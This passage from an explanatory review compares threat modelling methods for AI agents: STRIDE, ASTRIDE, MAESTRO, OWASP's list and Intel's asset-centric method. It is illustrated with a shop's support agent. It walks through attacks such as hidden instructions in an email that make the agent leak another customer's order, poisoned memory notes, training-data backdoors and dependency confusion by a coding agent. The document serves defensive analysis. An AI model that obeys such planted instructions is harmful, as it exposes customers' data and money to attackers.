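Most of the ASTRIDE paper is about automating the analysis. Three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, each examine a data flow diagram and list the threats, the affected components and possible mitigations. The language model gpt-oss then reconciles the three lists into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 automatically generated records, each with a diagram and labelled threats. They trained the vision-language models on two thirds of the records and divided the rest equally between validation and testing.

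They first evaluate loss, a measure of a model's error. For the model whose curves they show, the validation loss was up to three times the training loss. They acknowledge signs of overfitting, which means the model may have learned the training diagrams better than the general task.

The paper also compares the output of two models before and after training. For the component that processes prompts, the Llama model listed only prompt injection at first, but also listed context poisoning and unsafe use of tools after training. In the final example, gpt-oss combines the lists from different models.

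None of this measures accuracy. The models' training data included labels for threats of this kind, so naturally they named more of them afterwards, and a longer list isn't necessarily more correct. About 200 records were available for testing, but Bandara and colleagues don't report what share of the threats the models found or how many false alarms they raised. They also don't compare ASTRIDE with human analysts or plain STRIDE. Their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification" goes well beyond this evidence.

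### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in February 2025. It starts from the parts of an agent system rather than from kinds of harm. The table applies its seven layers to the shop and the hidden email.

| Layer | At the shop | Role in the email attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The provider's language model | The model follows the hidden instructions and outputs a call to the order look-up |
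| 2. Data operations | Help pages, order records and customer notes | The look-up retrieves another customer's order |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The code that builds prompts and runs tools | The code runs the look-up without checking whose order it is |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and stored credentials | The agent program's credentials give it access to every order |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitoring | The log shows an ordinary look-up and reply, so nobody notices |
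| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and privacy duties across the other layers | No rule limits the agent to the sender's own orders |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, staff and the payment service | The email arrives and the reply goes out |

The attack enters at Layer 7 and passes through the code in Layer 3 to the model in Layer 1. The model's output goes back to Layer 3, which uses the access granted in Layer 4 to fetch an order from Layer 2. The stolen details then leave through Layer 7, and Layers 5 and 6 don't detect or prevent any of this.

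Huang lists typical threats for each layer, 50 in total. A team assigns its components to the layers, adapts each list to its own system and looks for threats that cross layers. It then assesses likelihood and impact, plans and implements mitigations, and monitors the result.

STRIDE per element has no direct counterpart to the search across layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (Layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's data store (Layer 2), which corrupts the next update of the model (Layer 1). An analyst who considers each element separately could miss this chain, although a threat tree might reveal it.

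For the shop, Layer 5 is probably the most useful because the team's diagram has no logs. The shop should record the prompts that led to each refund so that it can settle disputes. Those prompts contain customers' personal data, which could leak from the log, a threat that Huang lists under this layer. Much of the rest doesn't apply, because the threats in Layer 6 concern AI agents that work as security tools, and several of the 13 in Layer 7 concern marketplaces where users find and pay for agents.

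MAESTRO doesn't solve the problem of overlapping categories either. Bishop Fox discusses prompt injection under Layer 7, whereas Leath and Huang trace it from Layer 1 through Layer 3 to Layer 4. Huang's original lists don't name prompt injection under any layer, and he mentions it only in a separate discussion of chatbots that accept almost any input.

Even a single source can apply MAESTRO's layers inconsistently. Bishop Fox assigns the same problem, an agent with too much access to the approval data, to Layer 6 in one example and Layer 4 in the next. Zambare and colleagues list "Planning + Reasoning" and "Memory + Reasoning" in their column for MAESTRO layers, but the framework has no layers with those names. Any objection to STRIDE because its categories overlap therefore applies to MAESTRO too.

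In one of the few practical trials, Zambare and colleagues applied MAESTRO to an agent that monitors network traffic and confirmed two of the threats on a prototype. Replaying traffic overloaded the agent, and altering its log file corrupted its memory. In these tests, updates slowed and the computing load rose. They conclude that the findings verify MAESTRO's viability. The trial shows that the attacks work, but one is denial of service and the other is tampering with a data store, and an analyst using STRIDE per element would check for both.

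### OWASP's list as a catalogue

OWASP's guide, which reached version 1.1 in December 2025, lists 17 threats to agents (T1 to T17). It doesn't prescribe a method, so a team can use it to check the results of either STRIDE or MAESTRO.

The guide organises the threats under six questions. For the shop, the answers are as follows:

- **Does the agent decide its own steps?** Yes. An attacker could therefore redirect its goals, and the team might be unable to trace its decisions.
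- **Does it rely on memory?** Yes, on the customer notes. OWASP describes an attacker who corrupts shared memory in a customer service application with false refund policies.
- **Does it use tools?** Yes. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gets a customer service agent to extract valuable customer records and then email them out.
- **Does it depend on authentication?** Yes, since the agent needs to know which customer it is answering.
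- **Does it need people?** Yes, for refunds above 100 euros. An attacker could flood the support staff with requests until they approve them without proper checks.
- **Does it involve several agents?** No, so the team can skip the three threats under this question.

The agent doesn't run code the model writes, so the team can also drop the threat about unexpected code execution. That leaves 13 threats to compare with its own findings. The flood of approval requests is a useful addition, because a team thinking about denial of service would normally consider servers rather than staff.

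OWASP's entries also overlap heavily. In one worked example, the guide identifies 11 threats to an office assistant with access to a user's email, files and calendar. Eight of them begin with indirect prompt injection. Separate entries still help where the consequences need different controls, since a check on what enters the customer notes wouldn't stop a bad refund. But a team that copied all eight into its threat model might think it had eight unrelated problems.

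In the same month, OWASP (2025) released a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications and updated the longer list to match. The first entry is agent goal hijack, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions. The hidden email fits this entry and the next two, tool misuse and privilege abuse. The short list is easier to remember, but the 17 threats and their scenarios are more useful for checking a particular system.

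### Is MAESTRO too complex?

OWASP recognises MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE. It chose not to structure its guide around MAESTRO because methodologies can create "cognitive barriers" for newcomers, and because MAESTRO covers traditional software and machine-learning threats as well as those specific to agents. Huang is himself a core contributor to the guide, so the decision hardly suggests hostility to MAESTRO.

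Other practitioners have raised the same concern. In *Decoding Mastro*, a podcast episode about Huang's article, Tarandach, Coles and Romeo discuss how complex MAESTRO might be for developers. Shostack, who recommends his own alternative, rates the effort of learning MAESTRO as "very high", partly because it doesn't follow the four-question framework, and the effort of using it as high. He did not evaluate how detailed or unique its threats are, so his comparison covers the effort MAESTRO takes but not its benefits.

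Dandy reports in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that when Shostack's company uses long catalogues of AI threats with clients, engineers spend an afternoon on a catalogue, keep arriving at threats they already knew from STRIDE, and lose interest. Dandy doesn't name MAESTRO, and the company sells threat modelling training, but the account is plausible because most of MAESTRO's Layer 4 would be familiar to anyone who has secured a cloud service.

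MAESTRO's supporters have replied in two ways, one of which is to limit when people use it. The online playbook *MAESTRO* calls the framework "likely overkill" for a simple call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy. For anything more complex, it says layered analysis will reveal threats that traditional methods miss. This is a very low threshold, and the playbook's introduction offers no comparison to support the claim. The playbook's procedure has ten phases, up from six steps in Huang's article.

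The other reply is to automate threat modelling. Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into TITO, an open-source tool that scans a program's code for threats and can run whenever a developer proposes a change. In their demonstration, TITO scanned an assistant with five tools in about three seconds and identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The most interesting finding was a path from a user's message, through the model, to tools that could run commands and change files without any permission check.

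That is a serious flaw, and a tool that finds it in seconds is useful. However, Leath and Huang don't report how many threats TITO missed or how many of its findings were wrong. They claim that MAESTRO contributes something STRIDE alone cannot, but they didn't have an analyst examine the same assistant with STRIDE. TITO also works mainly on Layers 1 to 3, since much of the evidence for the other layers lies outside the code. It produced 204 recommended mitigations for one moderately complex agent. Automation reduces the effort of learning the framework, but someone still has to decide which mitigations are worth doing.

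### When each is worth its cost

For the shop, plain STRIDE on the redrawn diagram is the best starting point. The team should add ASTRIDE's reminder that text can act as an instruction, then use OWASP's list to look for gaps. Both additions take little effort, and the team can use OWASP's questions to discard what doesn't apply. The team has little reason to adopt ASTRIDE's software until someone measures how accurately it finds threats.

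MAESTRO is more useful when an organisation trains or hosts its own models, runs several agents that exchange messages, or has separate teams for data, agent code and infrastructure. More of its threat lists apply to such systems, and the people responsible for each layer can answer questions about it. Bishop Fox recommends using STRIDE for the wider system and MAESTRO for a closer look at the AI.

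The shop could do this selectively. Layer 5 is worth an hour of the team's time now because the diagram has no logs. If the shop later let its agent negotiate returns with a courier company's agent, Layer 7 and the threats the team skipped under OWASP's sixth question would also become relevant.

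## How does an asset-centric analysis work?

In an asset-centric analysis, the team starts with what it needs to protect and works out how much of that an attacker could see or control. STRIDE and MAESTRO both start with the parts of a system instead.

Asset-centric analysis is much older than AI agents. In 1999, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published the framework behind OCTAVE, a method for assessing an organisation's information security risks. *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) describes the method's three phases. First, staff from across the organisation choose the assets most critical to its success and identify threats to them. They then examine the computer systems for weaknesses, and finally plan how to reduce the risks. Allegro, the 2007 version, concentrates on information. The analyst finds every place that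 stores, transports or processes a piece of information and looks for threats in each one.

NIST's *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) similarly proposes modelling attack and defence for selected data within a system. Aouad, who writes for the security vendor IriusRisk, notes that this narrow focus would exclude an outage of a system that doesn't hold the selected data. The guide is still a draft, although NIST said in January 2025 that it plans to finalise it.

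In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid adapted asset-centric analysis for AI. They start by observing that few companies now build a whole AI system themselves. The data, the training and the finished product may each be on different infrastructure, and a weakness in one place may matter only when combined with a weakness in another. The team that ships the product often can't see how its model was built.

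### Assets and capabilities

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count an object as an asset even if it matters only because it protects something else. An encryption key is worthless on its own, but it is an asset because an attacker who wants encrypted personal data must be able to read both the data and the key.

An asset-centric analysis can divide AI assets into eight types: inputs, outputs, output details (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings such as the model's architecture), the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, and the results of doing so. A language model's inputs include tool descriptions and tool results as well as the user's text.

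A capability over an asset is the degree of sight or control that an adversary has, or could gain, over it. Security staff usually record only whether an attack would harm an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Intel paper divides the first two more finely, which gives nine capabilities:

- Four are forms of control. An attacker may make arbitrary changes, make limited changes, influence the asset (affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset) or contribute to it (add data without being able to read the rest).
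- Four are forms of sight. An attacker may inspect the asset, partially inspect it, indirectly inspect it (learn about it from side effects, such as how long a model takes to answer) or monitor it.
- The last is the ability to withhold the asset, so that others can't use it.

Stronger capabilities include weaker ones, so someone who can change anything in a dataset can normally also read it, add to it and delete it. Contributing is the weakest form of control, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call it "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI" because it is all an attacker needs for prompt injection and some kinds of data poisoning.

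An attacker's capability over one part of an asset becomes a weaker capability over the whole. In one of the paper's examples, a flaw lets an attacker rewrite the descriptions of a language model's tools. The attacker can write anything in those descriptions but can't see the user's question, which the surrounding code puts into the same prompt. The attacker can therefore only contribute to the complete prompt, which is enough to plant instructions.

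### Mapping what attackers could gain

In the first phase, the team builds an "adversary footprint", a list of assets with the capabilities an attacker could gain over each. The team works through data collection, model training and deployment in turn. At each stage, it records what an attacker could do with each vulnerability that its existing security analysis has found.

Suppose a company collects training images with a camera. Someone could put a misleading object in front of the lens, which counts as a limited change to the data. They could also disable the camera, which would withhold the data, or alter the images in local storage. The team records each capability without yet needing to know what anyone would use it for.

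Access to the dataset changes from stage to stage. Software that collects data has to write to it, training software only needs to read it, and a deployed model doesn't include it. Someone who queries the deployed model can still inspect the training data indirectly, because models memorise some of it.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues designed this phase for people who aren't AI specialists. A hardware security expert may know that disturbing a chip in a certain way lets an attacker briefly alter a model's parameters, but not know which attacks on AI this makes possible. The expert can record the capability and leave the rest to the second phase.

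The team also has to deal with consumed assets, which are models, datasets or libraries that someone else made through a process the team can't inspect. Because it can't search that process for vulnerabilities, the team writes down what an attacker might have been able to do before the asset arrived. The safest assumption would be that an attacker had full control, but then no company could use anyone else's model. The Intel paper therefore allows milder assumptions if the team can justify them, for example with a record of the asset's origin and history, the producer's reputation, or a fact about the asset itself, such as a model being widely used and studied by researchers.

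In this process, teams choose from the scale and give a reason, though the paper says it lets them "quantify" their assumptions. The reasons vary in strength. A dataset's verifiable history is direct evidence about that dataset, but a model's popularity is much weaker evidence, because a hidden trigger may have no effect in ordinary use and millions of people could miss it.

The shop uses its language model through the provider's interface. The team might reasonably assume that outsiders can't change the model's parameters, since the provider has strong commercial reasons to protect them. If the provider collects training data from public web pages, the team would find it harder to rule out that outsiders could add to that data, because anyone can publish a web page.

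Two products that use the same model can share these assumptions, because they concern how the producer made the model rather than what each customer does with it. Each team still has to check that the reasons for them hold and work out what they mean for its own product.

### Breaking a known attack into its requirements

In the second phase, an analyst takes each known attack and identifies the assets involved and the minimum capability the attacker needs over each asset. The results form a knowledge base that doesn't depend on any particular product.

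The paper's main example is a backdoor attack on an image classifier that screens online adverts for racist or extremist content. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a faint pattern of visual noise, to training images labelled "benign". The classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless advert. The attacker then lays the same pattern over a prohibited advert, which passes the filter.

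An attacker could get the trigger into the training data in several ways. They could publish a dataset that already contains it, or break into the company's storage and alter the images there. In both cases, the attacker makes limited changes, since an obvious pattern might attract attention. They could also compromise the software that produces altered copies of images during training. Companies rarely keep or review those copies, so the attacker could change them in any way. Finally, the attacker could submit innocent-looking images to a system that collects new training data, without access to anyone else's data or to the company's systems.

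The knowledge base records the weakest of these, so the backdoor attack has two requirements:

- **Training dataset:** contribute.
- **Inference inputs** (the adverts the finished classifier examines): make limited changes.

The attacker needs both to poison the training data and to submit an advert that carries the pattern. The pattern has no effect on the classifier unless the training data was poisoned, and the attack still fails if the company won't sell the attacker advertising space.

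The team uses the minimum to catch every version of the attack. If the entry required limited changes to the training data, a company that had secured its storage but accepted images from the public would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

In the matching step, a program or an analyst checks the footprint for a capability that satisfies each requirement of each attack. If every requirement has a match, the attack is in scope, and the team can see which vulnerabilities or assumptions supplied the matches. Otherwise the attack is out of scope, and the team records which requirement had no match. When researchers publish a new attack, the team adds an entry for it and compares it with the same footprint.

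The team can address a threat at a different point from where it originates. Retraining a model to remove a backdoor is expensive, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest checking the model's output against a second model or another source. For instance, a self-driving car could compare its image classifier's output with readings from a laser sensor.

### A coding agent that installs the wrong package

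The Intel paper also applies the method to an agent that writes and compiles Rust programs. In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker publishes a malicious package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private package. A prompt then leads the agent to add a package with that name to a project without specifying the private registry. When the agent builds the project, the build tool downloads the public package and the attacker's code runs.

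The paper lists four requirements: write access to the file that names the project's dependencies, the ability to start a build, influence over the code the model generates, and knowledge of how the company has set up its private packages. The first two are normal permissions for a coding agent. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that a traditional analysis would focus on the environment where the code runs, whereas theirs reveals the whole attack path.

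But their list omits the malicious package on the public registry, which the attack requires. If the company had already registered its private names there, the attack as described would fail. An incomplete entry like this could lead a team to overlook a simple control, and the matching step would report the attack as possible even with that control in place.

### The email attack as a chain

The paper's example of rewritten tool descriptions applies almost unchanged to the shop. An outsider who sends an email controls all of its text and can't see the rest of the prompt, so they can contribute to the prompt as a whole. They need five capabilities to obtain another customer's order.

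| Asset | Minimum capability | How the outsider gains it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's order number | Inspect | Guesses it or reads it on a parcel | Random numbers prevent guessing, but not reading a parcel |
| The prompt | Contribute | Sends an email | The agent stops reading email |
| The model's call to the order look-up | Influence | Hides instructions in the email | Ordinary code chooses the order instead of the model |
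| The result of the look-up | Influence | The tool returns whichever order the call names | The ownership check |
| The agent's reply | Inspect | The program answers the sender | The program sends order details only to the address on the order |

The attack fails if any one of these is missing. With the ownership check, the look-up returns nothing even if the model follows the hidden instructions. If the shop instead controls where the reply goes, the other customer receives a puzzling email about their own order and the outsider receives nothing.

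Each control also limits the damage if the other fails. The ownership check depends on knowing who sent the email, so an outsider who forges the other customer's address would get past it. But the reply would go to the real customer if the program takes the address from the order record and ignores any reply address in the email.

The method treats a capability as either present or absent, so it doesn't count controls that only reduce an attacker's chance of success. A filter for suspicious emails and training the model to resist planted instructions therefore don't belong in the last column, because an outsider who succeeds once in 200 attempts can still influence the model's calls. This is a serious limitation for systems built on language models, although it does direct attention to controls that work regardless of the model's output.

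The order number is an asset that appears in the table but not in the team's diagram. It is a stepping stone, like the encryption key, and the shop may be treating it as public by printing it on every parcel.

The team can reuse most of this work for the next attack, in which a customer tries to get a refund that staff have already refused. The customer needs to contribute to the prompt and influence the agent's call to the payment service. The first capability is already in the footprint, and the second comes from the same weakness as influence over the look-up. The team can therefore see quickly that the attack is in scope and that neither the ownership check nor the rule about reply addresses would stop it. The team needs a different control, such as code that checks for an earlier refusal before paying.

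The false entry in the customer notes works the same way, but with a delay, because anyone who adds to the notes also adds to every later prompt that includes them.

### Where the method falls short

The shop's team could fill in the table because it already knew about the email attack. The matching step compares the footprint with attacks in the knowledge base, so it can't find an attack that nobody has entered. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues are still building that knowledge base. The first phase can reveal some threats without it, because a vulnerability that lets someone read a stored dataset obviously allows theft. But the analysis can find threats that combine several assets only if the knowledge base already has an entry for them.

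The first phase also relies on other methods to find vulnerabilities. The look-up that returns any order goes into the footprint only if someone has noticed the flaw, perhaps by applying STRIDE to the diagram. Intel's method adds to an existing threat model and can't replace one.

Entries may not transfer well between kinds of AI. The backdoor entry requires limited changes to the inputs, which makes sense for an advert. At the shop, an outsider can only contribute to the prompt, which the paper's scale ranks as weaker than making limited changes. Strict matching would therefore put the backdoor attack out of scope, even if an outsider had poisoned the provider's training data. Yet a trigger phrase in an email might be enough to activate a backdoor in a language model. The shop would need a separate entry for language models, or a clear rule on whether "input" means the email or the whole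 prompt.

The published matching step can also produce false alarms, because it checks whether someone could hold each required capability but not whether the same adversary could hold them all. A company might give an encryption key to one administrator and the encrypted data to another so that neither can read the data alone. The matching step would combine their access and report that theft is possible, which is correct only if the two work together or an outsider compromises both. The paper advises teams to consider adversaries with different levels of access, but its algorithm doesn't use that information in matching. A team could fix this by recording who could gain each capability and running the match separately for each adversary or plausible alliance.

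The paper also doesn't use its scale consistently. Its first-phase algorithm lists "Read, Write, Execute, etc." as examples of capabilities, and its case study of a company's document-search system uses similar terms, but "Execute" isn't one of the nine capabilities. For a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, the case study lists the "ability to bypass prompt filtering mechanisms" as a requirement, which describes a successful attack rather than a degree of sight or control. People can work around loose wording, but a program can't match a requirement to a footprint that uses different terms. Separate teams will probably also apply the scale inconsistently, which would make it difficult to share their results, one of the method's main claimed benefits.

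Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report no measured comparison with any other method. They have built a program that automates the matching but give no figures for the threats it found or missed, the false alarms it raised, or the time it saved. In the document-search case, the main finding is that clever prompts might get past the filter, which an experienced analyst would have suspected at the start.

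### Working from a catalogue of attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by their role in an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the catalogue grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November, when it also had 42 case studies. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reported in May that one of its projects had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, with wider coverage of agents.

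Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the use of such a catalogue "top-down". The team takes an attack and checks whether each step could happen in its product. It has to look at the product again for each new attack, and it can't check steps that would take place inside a supplier's systems. The researchers call their own method "bottom-up" because the team analyses its product once and then compares the result with any number of attacks.

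The rapid growth of ATLAS partly supports their argument. Re-examining a product for 18 new techniques in a month would be a lot of work. But under Intel's method, someone must still break each new attack into minimum capabilities, and the paper doesn't estimate how long that takes. A company that did this alone for a single product might save very little time. The saving would be much larger if one organisation wrote the entries and everyone else used them.

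This is why Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. ATLAS provides the large collection of attacks that Intel's matching step needs, while the footprint shows what attackers could do to one product, which a general catalogue can't show. The researchers suggest adding asset requirements to ATLAS entries so that a team could work in either direction.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense already combines some of these ideas. In February 2026, it mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that the attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint works for the same reason as removing a required capability. In the Center's *Condensed Process*, a short procedure for teams with only days available, the team draws a data flow diagram and marks the components whose failure would defeat the organisation's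 purpose. The team then applies a method such as STRIDE and considers which techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, someone could use against those components.

### Should a team start from assets?

Shostack has argued against this for almost twenty years. In a 2007 post on Microsoft's security blog, *The Trouble with Threat Modeling*, he describes earlier processes at the company, some with as many as 11 steps, in which engineers were asked to list their assets. He writes that a security expert might be able to name the assets of the Windows graphics library, but anyone else would "come to a screeching halt".

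He made a broader case in his 2014 book, which he quotes and defends in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?* (2014). He writes that there is "no direct line from assets to threats", so a team that has listed its assets still needs another method to find what could go wrong. At best, the team can use the list to decide what to look for in a model of its software, and he thinks it might as well start by drawing the model.

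It is also hard to know which assets to list. Shostack's *Assets, Again* distinguishes three meanings of "asset": things the team wants to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones. His *Threat modeling the Dread Pirate Roberts way* adds that there is no guidance on which assets are worth including and no clear point at which the list is finished.

In *The Asset Trap*, Shostack gives an example from the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers targeted the US government through a supplier's software. A news report speculated that they might have taken nuclear secrets or vaccine data. Shostack bet that they most wanted the keys mail servers use to sign outgoing emails, because those keys would let them forge messages from officials that would pass any validity check. He says he doesn't know whether he or the reporter was right. He worries that defenders who guess wrongly about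 attackers' aims will protect the wrong things.

Gunnar Peterson, who reviewed the book favourably, replied that starting from software suits software companies better than banks or healthcare companies. More people at banks and healthcare companies can discuss accounts and confidential data than can discuss code, and the resulting threats are easier to connect to the business. Shostack agrees that assets help make that connection, but in his experience they come up after a team has found a problem in the software.

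Shostack answers Peterson with the example of a retail bank. Its main asset is money, which moves between accounts in only one system, the general ledger. But nearly everything else the bank runs can reach the ledger, including the website that displays balances and the software that calculates taxes. A team that lists all of this ends up with a model of the software, and this route takes more effort because the team also needs people to explain the business processes. He concludes that the right starting point depends on who is doing the work. People who know the software should start with it, while a consultant to senior managers may have to start by tracing the money.

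Intel's method deals with some of these objections. Its eight asset types give a team a starting list, and the requirements of known attacks link assets to threats. Those requirements can also identify stepping stones that the team wouldn't have thought to protect. But Shostack's point that a list of assets still needs another method applies to the Intel paper too, because its first phase starts from vulnerabilities the team has already found.

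In February 2026, Microsoft advised teams to "start with assets, not attacks", on the same blog that had carried Shostack's complaint. It lists five common assets: user safety, user trust, the privacy and security of sensitive data, the integrity of instructions and other text in the prompt, and the integrity of an agent's actions and their effects. This advice conflicts with Shostack's view less than it appears to. He was writing for engineers who might be responsible for a single component, whereas the 2026 post covers whole AI systems, and its next piece of advice is to understand how the system really operates.

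User safety and trust don't fit Intel's scale, since no attacker can "inspect" a customer's safety. Microsoft includes them because it believes teams often neglect abstract assets, even though failures there do the most lasting damage. It offers no figures to support this. More practically, it suggests using the list to decide what the system must never do.

The shop's team knows its software, so it has good reason to begin with the diagram, as Shostack recommends. It should still go through Microsoft's list afterwards. For example, a customer might email to ask whether a lamp with a cracked cable is safe to use until the replacement arrives, and the agent might say yes. No attacker is involved, and neither STRIDE nor Intel's matching step would lead the team to look for this failure. Listing user safety as an asset probably would. The team could then decide that the agent must never give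 advice on damaged electrical goods, and have the program pass such emails to the support staff.

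## Which methods find the threats that matter?

Researchers usually test a threat modelling method by having people apply it to a system and comparing the threats they list with a reference list. Two figures summarise the comparison:

- **Precision** is the share of the analysts' threats that are correct: correct ÷ (correct + incorrect).
- **Recall** is the share of the reference threats that the analysts found: correct ÷ (correct + overlooked).

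Suppose the support agent faces 20 real threats. If the shop's team lists 15 threats and 12 of them are real, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.6.

In practice nobody knows all the real threats to a system, so recall depends on who wrote the reference list and how. Neither precision nor recall reflects how important each threat is, so a team with a recall of 0.95 could still have missed the one threat that would drain the shop's refund budget.

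Researchers have measured STRIDE on ordinary software several times. The evidence for AI systems is much thinner.

### How much do students find with STRIDE?

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen say they made the first measurements of STRIDE, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (2015). They followed 57 master's students over three years of a university course.

In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. Each team drew a data flow diagram, examined it using STRIDE per element and a catalogue of 12 threat trees, and wrote up its findings. This took an average of 25 person-hours for a diagram of about 14 elements (counting data flows), close to the size of the shop's diagram. The students had more training than most threat modellers at Microsoft, who reportedly had no more than two hours.

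On average, a team found 21 correct threats, missed 39 and listed five incorrect ones. Precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.36. The students found 1.8 correct threats per hour, excluding write-up time.

The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. The median recall, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.26, which is lower than the average. Teams that spent longer on the task didn't find more threats, but teams that rated the search as more difficult did. The students generally didn't realise how much they had missed.

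The students missed more denial of service threats than threats of any other category, almost three times as many as they correctly identified. About half of their repudiation entries were incorrect, often because they described a threat too vaguely for anyone to judge whether it could happen.

A recall of 0.36 means the teams covered 36% of the applicable entries in the catalogue, not 36% of everything that could go wrong. The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in a tree, so a real threat missing from the catalogue would have counted as an error.

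The students also had that catalogue in front of them while they worked, yet they overlooked threats it listed. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's experience that threat trees were effective at keeping its teams from missing known attacks. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. They had the impression that the number of entries overwhelmed the students, since the tree for denial of service alone leads to 20. Giving teams a longer list of attacks may therefore not improve threat modelling for AI.

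In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had authentication and authorisation controls. Their diagrams were more than three times as large. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, close to the earlier results. The rate fell to 0.5 correct threats per hour, but with only four teams the drop could be due to chance.

There was also some evidence that year that STRIDE improves a design. Before the analysis, the teams assumed that the system would authenticate its users. Afterwards they called for hard-to-guess credentials, encrypted transmission, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. There was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the same system. Scandariato and colleagues present the result only as a preliminary observation.

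### Does it help to look at two elements at once?

STRIDE per interaction examines connected pairs of elements, such as a customer and the agent program they email, instead of one element at a time. Many practitioners would like this kind of wider view.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested both versions of STRIDE with 110 master's students. They randomly divided the students into 27 teams, 14 using STRIDE per element and 13 using STRIDE per interaction, and gave each team a four-hour session to analyse a home monitoring system.

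Average precision was 0.60 with both versions. Recall was 0.62 with STRIDE per element and 0.49 with STRIDE per interaction, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028). The per-element teams also found slightly more correct threats and worked slightly faster, but those differences could be due to chance. Tuma and Scandariato suggest that the more complicated reference chart for interactions slowed the other teams down.

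The chart could also mislead the shop. When an outside party sends input to a process, the chart directs the analyst to spoofing and repudiation. Neither category is likely to make the analyst consider that a customer's email might contain instructions for the model.

These students' higher recall does not show that they were better than the earlier ones, because Tuma measured recall differently. She wrote a separate reference list for each team's diagram instead of counting entries in a catalogue. Her criteria were also stricter, since a threat had to have the right location, category and attacker, a realistic description and some effect on an asset.

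*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) follows up on the experiment. Replications are rare in this field, but this one only compares two versions of the same checklist.

### Do teams find more important threats if they start from assets?

*Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE in industry. With eSTRIDE, a team first analyses its assets and extends the data flow diagram. It then looks for threats by following scenarios through the system instead of checking one element after another.

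In a preprint, Tuma and colleagues describe a study of 15 participants from two automotive organisations in different countries. In each organisation, two teams analysed the same system, one with each method. Teams found threats at the same rate with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

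This is the most relevant evidence on whether to start from assets, and it is moderately encouraging. Shostack worries that listing assets takes effort without leading to anything in particular. Here the extra work didn't reduce the number of threats found, and the teams seem to have spent their time on more serious ones. However, eSTRIDE still uses a diagram and STRIDE's categories, so the result supports adding assets to a software-centred analysis rather than replacing it.

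Only two teams used each method. One student team found 53 threats and another with identical training found eight, so one or two strong analysts could account for a difference of this size. The result also depends on how people judged priority. A team that has just decided which assets matter may rate threats to them more highly, which would explain part of the advantage.

### How does ThreatFinderAI work?

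The best-known attempt to test an asset-centric method on an AI system is von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. Their tool, ThreatFinderAI, automates the kind of look-up that Mauri and Damiani's analysts do by hand. It has seven steps:

1. The team describes the system's purpose and chooses a key asset and the security property that matters most for it, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
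2. The team draws the architecture, using a library of 72 labelled shapes for AI assets. It should include stages it doesn't control, such as the collection of a supplier's training data.
3. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing.
4. It looks them up in a graph that links assets to threats. The entries come from MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
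5. The team reviews the suggested threats, starting with those to the key asset, and keeps the relevant ones.
6. The tool suggests controls for those threats.
7. The team can estimate what the remaining risks might cost, and the tool simulates the losses.

To test the tool, four experts first worked without it to model threats to a planned platform for sharing clinical data and training models on that data. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They recorded 44 threats. The tool's graph contained 96, including all 44.

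Seven other people then watched a tutorial and used the tool on the same architecture, and four of them identified every relevant threat. Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that "participants effectively identified all potential threats".

### What did the four successful participants do?

*Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems*, a bachelor's thesis by Sharif (2023), describes the same experiment in more detail. Sharif used an earlier version of the tool whose threats came from ENISA's report. The table combines his results with the participants' backgrounds. He gives the length of the list only for participants who found everything.

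| Background | Knowledge of AI | Found all 44 threats? | Entries in list | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 1,668 | 55 |
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 901 | 70 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | Yes | 296 | 85 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | No | – | 52.5 |
| Information systems | Little or none | No | – | 52.5 |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | Yes | 1,232 | 75 |
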